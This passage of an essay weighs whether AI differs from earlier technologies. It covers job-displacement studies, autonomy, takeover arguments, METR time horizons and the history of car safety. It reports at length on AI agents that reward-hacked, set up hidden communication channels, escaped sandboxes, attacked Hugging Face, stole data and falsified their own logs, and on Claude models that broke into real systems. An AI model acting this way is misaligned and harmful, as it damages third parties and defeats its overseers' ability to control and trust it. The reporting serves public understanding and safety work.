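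Restrepo's result assumes that computers can do all valuable work, which he does not claim they can do now. Nor does the result imply that wages will be lower than they are today, since a × h could be large or small. It does mean that a society with such machines could not rely on growth to raise wages as it did in the later nineteenth century. Who owns the computing, and whether voters choose to share its profits, would therefore matter much more.

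### Is AI more like print after all?

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, March 2025) that systems like chatbots are a new way for people to use information that other people have gathered, rather than tireless workers who compete with them. They put these systems in the same family as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

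They compare language models to markets. A baker who buys flour doesn't need to know about the harvest, the miller's wages or the cost of fuel, because the price summarizes all of these. The summary leaves out a great deal, but it lets millions of strangers coordinate. A language model is similarly an imperfect summary of an enormous amount of human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter indirectly draws on thousands of earlier job applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training. On his blog, Shalizi (2025) called such models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

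On this view, people still have to observe the world, revise their beliefs and think of new goals, because a library cannot. Farrell and colleagues write that without innovation "there would be no point to imitation". If they are right, AI makes human discoveries more useful by spreading them, as print did, and belongs in the same reference class as print.

That would be less comforting than it sounds for people who argue from past fears, because Farrell and colleagues think earlier technologies of this kind raised *justified* concerns about misinformation, bias and the concentration of power. They also point out that editors, peer review and libel laws limited the harm from print only because people worked hard to establish them. They expect disputes over AI profits too, because writers want high prices for what they know and the companies that distribute it want to pay little. If a few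 companies own the models, they may keep most of the gains.

The article said that systems able to act on a changing world and revise their picture of it were "very far" from human capacities, but companies have since begun using agents that write and test software on their own. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) still call it a category error to see large models as on their way to becoming self-motivated agents. They may be right about motives, but an AI system can replace a worker without having motives of its own.

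A technology for using other people's knowledge can also replace a person. A translator who competes with a model is, in a sense, competing with the millions of human translators whose work it learned from, perhaps including herself, but she can still lose clients to it. Farrell and colleagues accept that AI can automate tasks only humans could do before, and note that earlier technologies displaced clerks, typists and the people who worked as "computers". Society may always need somebody to discover new things, but that doesn't mean it will need most people's work.

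### How much more do programmers produce?

Software is a good place to look for early signs of replacement, because programmers took up AI sooner than most workers and leave detailed records of what they do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It covers three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which arrived in 2022, suggests code as a programmer types. Agents came later and edit code alongside the programmer, and the newest agents work on a whole task unattended.

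The programmers chose when to start using each tool instead of being assigned it at random, so they may have started just as they were getting busy with a new project. To limit this problem, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a programmer who had been about as active over a twelve-week period one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The two groups had followed similar trends before the adopters got the tool. As a check, Demirer and colleagues also applied the method to coding tools without AI.

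Their estimates for programmers who adopted all three generations are below:

| Measure of work | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for others to review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Versions released to users | 1.3 times |

Programmers wrote far more code but released only about 30 percent more software. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when it is ready. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between AI's output and human effort at the next stage, meaning that one can't easily replace the other. At zero, extra AI output would be useless without more human effort, just as extra left shoes are useless without right ones.

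A small example shows what 0.25 means. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on reviewing it, and suppose that both matter equally and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, finished output is

(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

which also starts at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. If the machine then writes an unlimited amount of code, output rises by only 26 percent in total, because X⁻³ can't fall below zero and the reviewers are working no faster. The equal weights are invented for the example, but they show how a machine can be extremely good at one stage of a job and still leave people indispensable.

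For now, AI looks more like a complement to the people who review and release software than a substitute for them. This could change if it learns to do their part too. Demirer and colleagues find that autocomplete affected only the writing of code, while the agents that followed also helped at later stages. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the researchers expect AI to ease these bottlenecks as it improves. Reviewers would then lose the protection the formula implies, because machines would supply H as well.

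Customers may be another bottleneck. The number of new apps has risen in several large app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four stores the study covers. Either the extra apps are not very good or people have not found them yet. Unless people want many more apps, as they once wanted more cotton cloth, cheaper programming may mean fewer programmers. But the study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, and demand for that may be growing.

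Results from other occupations vary. Demirer and colleagues reviewed earlier research on AI at work, including studies of customer support, consulting, writing and law, and found that AI usually raised productivity by 15 to 50 percent. But in a randomized trial published in 2025, experienced programmers who used AI agents became 19 percent less productive. Many of these studies tested early chatbots or autocomplete tools, so they may be a poor guide to what current systems can do. They also measured how much people produced with AI's help, and higher output per worker can lead an employer to hire more people or fewer.

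### Are young workers losing out?

If AI is replacing people, employment records should eventually show it. The most closely watched evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford. They use payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how far a language model could help with or take over their tasks.

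The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment grew by about 6 percent from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, and employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent.

Workers aged 22 to 25 fared worse. Their employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by 10 percent in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, it would have stood at 110 percent of its starting level instead of 89 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore report a shortfall of 19 percent, since 89/110 is about 0.81. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, last updated on October 21, 2026, the decline for young workers in exposed jobs is still deepening.

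Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they had. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable losses. Base pay hardly changed, though the payroll figures leave out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined how people use AI in each occupation, using data Anthropic publishes on requests to its AI model Claude. The data separate requests that hand over a task from those in which the person and the model work together. Youth employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand over tasks, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly work with the model. This is roughly what one would expect if AI replaces workers in some jobs and complements them in others. However, Claude itself sorted the requests, and the data do not show what happened at work afterwards.

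Some other explanations have merit, but higher interest rates, which economists at Google blamed (Fortune, 2026), seem unlikely to explain much of the gap. Construction suffers when borrowing becomes expensive, yet it has little exposure to AI, and allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed the estimate. The gap also kept growing after rates peaked.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. A company whose staff work from home may be reluctant to hire beginners, who need someone nearby to teach them, and remote jobs tend to be highly exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and the change in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat the analysis with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline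 in the junior share of new hires. The two teams used different data and defined "junior" differently, so neither result refutes the other.

Education makes a larger difference. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, who may be struggling for other reasons, such as what they missed at school or college during the pandemic. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, youth employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced this to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero. However, adjusting for education could remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

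The payroll sample may also be unusual. It includes few very small firms, and its results differ from those of a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the Stanford team's summary of their results, says the evidence does not establish how much of the gap AI caused. An earlier update found that, with the strictest controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, so something other than AI probably caused the first part of it.

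Another study of American graduates, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), found no effect in government survey data for June, July and August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed did not change this conclusion.

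Both results could be correct. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a warehouse is not unemployed, but she is not working in an exposed occupation either. This would be better than mass unemployment, though she might still consider it a serious loss. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work, which gives a little more support to the remote-work explanation.

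The European evidence is just as mixed. *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?* (Bertheau, 2026) presents a French study by Bertheau and four colleagues. Since late 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3 percent in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, compared with 7.5 percent in the least exposed.

Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports a study by Germany's ifo Institute, which found that full-time employment of 20-to-24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by 14 percent after the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. But total employment grew by 1.8 percent in the most exposed occupations and shrank by 6.4 percent in the least exposed. The ifo researchers warn that the fall among young workers may simply reflect a smaller young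 population, or more young people staying longer in education.

The EU agency Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on young people across all 27 member countries. Between 2022 and 2025 the hiring rate fell from 17.9 to 15.9 percent for people aged 15 to 29, and from 10.2 to 8.9 percent for those aged 30 to 49. These are proportional falls of about 11 and 13 percent respectively. Eurofound classified occupations by how much people actually used AI, which is an advantage over ratings of what AI might do. But its younger group includes teenagers with summer jobs and people with ten years' experience, so the study could miss a problem that mainly affects graduates looking for their first job.

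AI has likely reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, probably including programming and customer service, but by less than the headline figure of 19 percent. None of these studies shows AI replacing workers in general. They also can't rule it out for more capable systems, just as employment figures from 1800, when weavers were doing well, would not have shown the power loom's coming effects.

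The Stanford team offer a possible reason why experienced workers have escaped so far. A language model learns from written material such as textbooks, manuals and code. It is less good at what people pick up through practice and from colleagues, which economists call tacit knowledge. In the payroll data, employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that depend on this kind of knowledge.

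But experienced workers were once beginners. A junior programmer used to fix small errors in other people's code and learn from a senior colleague's corrections. If a company gives that work to an AI agent, it saves her salary this year, but in ten years it may have nobody who can judge the agent's work. Schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, but an employer has less reason to pay for training, since a worker can take her skills to a competitor.

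## Does AI's autonomy make it unlike a tool?

An AI system that could do most people's jobs would still be a tool if it did only what people told it to do. Some critics doubt that it would. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post about his 2024 book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari writes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but not write new commentaries on it or compose a new holy book. AI can do both, he says, so it "isn't a tool—it is an agent".

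Harari told the IMF (2024) that AI, unlike an atom bomb, can decide whom to bomb. *When AI decides* (The News, 2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 he called AI a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

An AI that produces new ideas raises different worries from one that makes decisions. A system that writes a Bible commentary because a publisher asked for one may take some work away from a theologian, but the publisher is still in charge. Harari's claim about decisions weakens the comparison with older technology more, because human control was one reason the press and the power loom turned out well.

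### Three meanings of autonomy

People who call a machine autonomous may mean any of three things:

1. It runs unattended.
2. It chooses its own means to a goal that people have given it.
3. It acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it.

Plenty of old machines ran unattended. Public clocks struck the hours with nobody there to ring the bell. Many steam engines had a governor, a pair of spinning weights that let in less steam when the engine ran too fast. A boy could mind two power looms at once because the looms did most of the weaving.

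None of these machines chose how to do its job. A chess program does. A programmer gives it the goal of checkmate, and it finds moves the programmer never thought of. But it can only choose among legal chess moves, so nobody has to worry about what it will try. Sheepdogs choose how to do their job in a much less restricted setting, and shepherds have worked with them for thousands of years.

It is harder to find an old technology that acted against its owner's wishes. A boiler may explode, but it can't find a way around the repairs its owner makes to prevent another explosion. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the early internet much faster than he had intended. He could not call it back, but it could not invent new ways to spread beyond the few he had programmed. A sheepdog may disobey and chase the sheep, but the shepherd can retrain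 it or tie it up because he is more capable than the dog.

| | Runs unattended | Chooses its own means | Acts against the wishes of those in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | No | No | No |
| Public clock | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, within the rules | No |
| Morris's program | Yes | Barely | Yes, by accident |
| Sheepdog | For a while | Yes | Sometimes |
| AI agents in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

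A system that chooses its own means can act against people's wishes even if its goal hasn't changed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a game-playing agent from about ten years earlier that had to steer a boat around a race course. It learned to collect the same targets again and again instead of finishing the race. The agent earned points in a way its designers did not intend, which developers call reward hacking.

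### A system more capable than people

A boat going in circles in a video game is harmless. The fear of extinction is about a system that acts against people's wishes and is also too capable for them to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has roughly four steps:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behavior line by line, so they can't be sure what aims a system will end up with.
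2. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without people interfering.
3. A system much more capable than people could take those resources and keep people from switching it off.
4. People would then have no second try, because they could no longer correct the system.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that a system steer toward an outcome, as a chess program keeps choosing moves that lead to checkmate whether or not it wants to win. Andreessen's objection that a program is not alive and so cannot want anything therefore does not defeat the argument. The argument is easier to dispute at steps 1 and 3. Imperfect training might produce a system that is merely unreliable, and a system might be far better than people at programming without being better at everything it would need to overpower them.

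Some people who test AI systems now take step 3 seriously. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. She expects that if AI systems improve their successors in a feedback loop, the resulting systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". The article adds that people who say such things belong to a small community, and that others hotly contest many of their premises.

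### How long a task can AI do alone?

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

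P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where P is the chance that the system succeeds, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

A 50 percent success rate is a low standard for unsupervised work, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for 80 percent success. If, for illustration, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent one, a system with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would reach 80 percent success only on tasks of up to ten hours.

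The 2025 paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, can finish tasks about a working week long, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

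A system with a 40-hour horizon may finish a task much sooner than a person would, so the figure does not mean that the system works for 40 hours. It also does not mean that the system can do a week of anyone's job. The estimates depend on which tasks METR uses. When it changed its tasks in January 2026, the models' horizons shifted somewhat, though METR (2026) reported that the new values were generally within the old margins of error.

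The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks, with estimates of how long people would need. It also tried tasks that require judgment. Models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff, who scored them, considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

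AI systems also do less well in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents finished 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23 percent in March. At that rate, the tasks that agents complete half the time are a few hours long at most, rather than a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such records to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

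Both results can be right, because METR's tasks mostly have a clear goal and an automatic check, while a researcher's assignments often have neither. But people can't rely much on an agent's poor judgment to keep it from breaking into computers, because it can easily check whether it got in. None of these figures shows whether an agent will stay within the limits people set for it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

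In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve secret text. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. It left out many of the safeguards in its public products to find out what the models could do.

Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could use the flaw in the way the task required. The agents looked for ways to cheat, found a way to leave messages for one another, and got onto the internet. The most active were those assigned to the 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

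*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. It counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. The agents ran commands on dozens of its servers and took some private data.

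The agents wanted information about the scoring. They had already found a way to produce the secret text by cheating. After reading a published paper about the test, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text, so they looked for a way to make the cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Hindustan Times reported that the stolen material raised the agents' scores, but OpenAI says it did not.

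Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI's security alert came on July 19. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an unauthorized message board, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how serious this was.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and joined anyway, because it might help the group's cheating research. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent soon took part. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, the text that a model writes as it works through a problem, that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then cited its goal. The agents' chains of thought make it hard to believe early accounts that made them sound fairly innocent. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent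 "wasn't trying to break things", and Fortune suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

Some agents refused. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and did not take part. Another hesitated to harm a real company's systems but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

These agents were autonomous in all three ways, though their goal, passing a test that OpenAI had given them, still came from people. How they pursued it fits Yudkowsky and Soares's second step. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Others risked failing their tasks to get information for the group.

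The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries. All the false entries the investigators noticed were small trials, but they could not rule out that they had missed more skillful ones, which would be harder to find. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans rather than the automatic scorer.

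OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, who spent six days at the company's offices. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they could not run the main model themselves. They did not study whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances. They acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

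OpenAI quarantined the main model, paused some training, and now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in tests of models this capable. It is also training its models to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

### Claude in the wrong place

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them its model Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open, so Claude reached those systems without escaping from the test environment.

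In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public website, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model took the company's passwords and used them to get further into its systems. Early on, Mythos 5 had written that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

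In four other runs, an older model, Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but continued. A newer test model stopped after concluding that it had entered a real system, though Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner.

Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its description fits the facts it reports. Mythos 5 chose its own means to the goal Anthropic had set, and was wrong about where it was. In the Opus runs, the model came closer to acting against people's wishes, although in two of them it had reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

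Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while more than nine in ten of OpenAI's group of 533 agents joined the attack. The two figures count different things, but they suggest that misbehavior depends heavily on the situation, such as whether the task is impossible and whether agents are urging one another on. At Anthropic's rate, a million runs would still produce about 43 break-ins. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

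Anthropic is cautious about inferring from its three models that more capable systems behave better, since the evidence comes from separate accidents and not a controlled comparison. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was also new, and OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to it. How a system behaves seems to depend on what its training rewards as well as on how capable it is.

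The incidents support the first step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because developers got behavior they neither intended nor foresaw. They support the third step much less, because OpenAI was able to stop the tests and nobody has yet faced a system that could prevent that.

### Does hands-on use keep people in charge?

Hoffman accepts part of Harari's point. In a talk at the Wharton business school, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he said that AI particularly "freaks people out" because "it's an agent". He thinks people distrust AI because they worry about losing their own agency, and he encouraged them to experiment with it to find out how it can help them do more at work and at home. In the introduction to *Superagency*, Hoffman asks what will happen to human agency if AI systems can one day replace people entirely. He wants billions of people to have hands-on access to AI so that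 society can learn as it goes and correct its course.

This is a good answer to worries about a system that runs unattended or chooses its own means. Someone who has used an AI agent for a month knows roughly which jobs she can leave to it and which results she has to check, much as a shepherd knows his dog. Wide use also gives companies a reason to make their products safe. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product.

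But OpenAI had built the main model in the attack for internal research and did not intend to release it. Practice with ChatGPT would not have given the public any control over it. Hands-on use can't keep people in charge of systems that only their developers use, and those may be the most capable ones. Hoffman also concedes that people start technological change but cannot fully control it.

### Is autonomy a human choice?

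Anoush Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, rejects Harari's distinction. She calls AI a tool and considers his view mistaken but increasingly dominant. Her argument is a useful reminder that companies build these systems and are responsible for them, but it doesn't settle what the systems will do. If a tool can find its own way onto the internet, we can't assume it will stay where someone put it just because it is a tool.

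The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people still choose how much autonomy a system gets. A bank could use a very capable system to draft loan decisions and still require an employee to approve each one. On this view, people should worry less about how capable a system is and more about what they allow it to do.

The incidents at both companies partly support them. Anthropic and its partner left an internet connection open, and OpenAI ran its tests without using monitoring it already had. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Different human choices would probably have prevented or limited the harm in both cases.

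However, OpenAI had also chosen to keep its agents off the internet and apart from each other, and the agents got around both restrictions. People can choose how much autonomy to give a system, but that choice protects them only if the restrictions hold and someone notices when they fail. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is therefore strong for systems that run unattended or choose their own means, but weaker for a system that acts against people's wishes. It would fail if that system were as capable as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine.

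### An old fear, and some old things out of control

The fear that technology is out of control is much older than AI agents. The French thinker Jacques Ellul wrote about it in *The Technological Society* (1954), and the American political theorist Langdon Winner traced its history in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). A defender of AI could call both books false alarms, since people have survived and continue to invent things.

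Ellul, though, worried that a society devoted to efficiency would keep adopting whatever methods worked best, leaving individuals little choice but to adapt. People who need a smartphone to see a doctor or park a car may agree with him. But his argument doesn't depend on machines disobeying anyone, so whether or not he was right, we can learn little from it about AI agents that break into servers.

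Markets and bureaucracies are a better precedent. They run without anyone in overall control and can produce results that no one chose. In a bank run, each customer withdraws her money to protect it, and together they ruin the bank. A government office may keep enforcing a rule that its own staff consider pointless. People have lived for centuries with powerful systems like these that can work against their wishes, and have learned to restrain them with audits, courts and elections, though often only after serious harm.

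Organizations differ from AI agents because people do their work. A company whose directors decided to poison a city would need chemists and drivers, and most of them would refuse or call the police. The need for people's cooperation limits what an organization can do against everyone's wishes, even if its rules and incentives are terrible. A large group of AI agents might not need any human help. Some of the agents in July also refused to take part, but the attack went on without them.

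## Would there be time to correct mistakes?

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its tests and began to fix the weaknesses its agents had used. People also corrected many older technologies after the damage had begun. Some feared technologies look harmless today partly because people made them safer, so their history is reassuring about AI only if people will have time to make AI safer too.

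### How cars became safer

The car is probably the best-documented example. The figures up to 1995 come from Cain's *Motor vehicle traffic fatalities and fatality rates*, and the 2025 estimate comes from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

| Year | US road deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
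|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.1 |
| 1941 | 38,142 | 11.4 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.9 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.5 |
| 1995 | 41,770 | 1.7 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.1 |

More people die on American roads now than in 1921 because Americans drive so much more, but a mile of driving is about twenty times safer.

Officials began with the roads and the drivers. In December 1924 Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, called a national conference on traffic deaths. According to Roads & Bridges' *not having impact*, the experts found that traffic rules varied among states and cities. Many roads still had a high crown built for horse-drawn vehicles, so drivers kept to the middle, dangerously close to oncoming cars. By 1935, 39 of the 48 states required a driver's license, though ABC 17 News reports that most of them did not require a test.

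For decades hardly anyone made manufacturers build safer cars. Weingroff (2021), in *A Moment in Time*, a history for the Federal Highway Administration, describes how Ford advertised a range of safety features in 1956. The model sold badly, and the industry dropped safety from its advertising. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed car makers for designs that made drivers' small errors fatal. General Motors hired private detectives to look for ways to discredit him. When this came out, the company's president had to answer for it at a Senate hearing, and the publicity made the book a bestseller. In September 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars, with no votes against the bill.

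By then about 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads, according to the sum of Cain's yearly figures. The law also took a long time to have its full effect. *Motor-Vehicle Safety* (1999), a review by the CDC, the US public health agency, lists the features that followed, such as windshields that resist shattering and steering wheels that absorb energy in a crash. Highway builders added guardrails, better lighting and poles that break away when a car hits them. Every new car had to have seat belts from 1968, but only about 11 percent of people wore them in 1981. The first state law requiring people to wear them came in 1984, and by 1997, 68 percent did. States also raised the drinking age and punished drunk drivers more severely.

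It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the 1966 law. The death rate fell by 77 percent between 1921 and 1966, before there were any federal standards, and by 80 percent between 1966 and 2025. The biggest one-year fall after the law came in 1974, when fuel was scarce and Congress had just lowered the speed limit to save it. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. NHTSA is the federal agency that sets those standards, so it was assessing its own work. Manufacturers might also have added some of the features anyway, though Ford's experience in 1956 suggests they would have done so slowly.

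Britain's factory laws took decades too. Parliament first limited the hours of apprentices in cotton mills in 1802, but nobody enforced the law properly. In 1833 Parliament barred children under nine from most textile mills and provided for four inspectors to cover the whole country. Women and teenagers in the mills got a ten-hour day only in 1847, 45 years after the first law.

### Hoffman's case for learning as we go

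Hoffman wants iterative deployment to do the same for AI, but earlier and continuously. He does not think experts or regulators can design the future in advance. He opposes bans and pauses because he thinks they freeze things as they are, and because rival companies and countries are unlikely to keep to them. He also thinks it would be very hard to get the whole world to agree.

Hoffman's argument is strong, because nobody could have written the 1966 safety standards in 1900. Engineers learned how cars kill people partly by studying crashes. Hoffman also writes that iterative deployment makes it easier to change "pace, direction, and even strategy" in response to new evidence. A company that stops training a model because its agents have broken into someone's computers is changing its pace for that reason, so it is following his method, whatever he thinks of pauses in general.

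Hoffman's method can work only if errors show themselves before they are disastrous, and if people can respond to them before the next change arrives. Car crashes met the first requirement very well. Everyone could see them, and each killed only a few people. Leaded petrol did not, because its effects on children were too slight for a doctor to notice. The response was slow in either case:

| Problem | Early warning or sign | Main response | Delay |
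|---|---|---|---|
| Long hours for children in cotton mills | 1802, first law | 1833, inspectors | 31 years |
| Deaths in car crashes | 1924, Hoover's conference | 1966, federal car standards | 42 years |
| Lead in petrol | 1922, Clark's letter | 1970s, first cuts | About 50 years |
| Damage to the ozone layer | 1974, first clear warning | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 years |

Even with other dates, it would be hard to get any of these delays below ten years. Correction could still work despite the delays because the technology changed slowly in the meantime. A car of 1966 was faster than one of 1924, but a rule about brakes or windshields would have made sense for both.

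### Is AI arriving too fast?

By 1500, half a century after Gutenberg, about one in nine of the European cities in Dittmar's data had a press. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its release. This comparison exaggerates the difference in speed, since a press was an expensive workshop and people can use ChatGPT on phones and computers they already own. Still, a flaw in a widely used AI system can reach more people in a week than lived in Europe in Gutenberg's time. Fast adoption also helps Hoffman's method, because a hundred million users will find most of the flaws quickly.

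Narayanan and Kapoor reply that adoption is slower than such numbers suggest. They distinguish between inventing a better model, building products with it, and reorganizing work in hospitals, banks and factories around those products. People and organizations can change only so fast. Factory owners needed decades to gain much from electricity, because they first had to redesign their factories. Adoption is slowest where mistakes could do the most harm, since managers and regulators want evidence before they trust a new system with patients or aircraft. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society has years to notice problems in most workplaces. The study of programmers by Demirer and colleagues fits this view, because an enormous increase in code led to only about 30 percent more released software.

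This is a good answer to fears about jobs, but a weaker one to fears about losing control. OpenAI had never released the main model in the attack on Hugging Face. No hospital or bank had to adopt it for it to do damage, so this danger depends on how fast the developers' own systems improve.

Lawmakers have much less time with AI. Congress took about 18 months to get from its first hearings on traffic safety in March 1965 to the law of September 1966, which is quick for a major law. If the length of task that AI systems can complete keeps growing as fast as The Information reported, it will increase about thirtyfold in 18 months. At the older, slower rate, it would still increase about sixfold. The danger does not grow in proportion to task length, but a law written for the systems that existed at the first hearing might be poorly suited to those that exist when it is signed.

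Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether people could adjust to new technology fast enough. His most hopeful answer was that humanity had been through similar tests before and seemed to have a knack for surviving them. That is close to the argument from past fears, but von Neumann did not think it was a reason to relax. He thought safety would depend on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

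### AI that helps to build AI

People designed the improvements to presses and looms. Early printers may have learned something from printed manuals, and engineers have long used computers to design computer chips, but people still did most of the thinking. AI systems may soon do much of the research that produces their successors. In the extreme case, which developers call recursive self-improvement, each system builds a better one without human help.

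*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of AI companies signed in July, warns that this could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. Amodei writes in his policy essay that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

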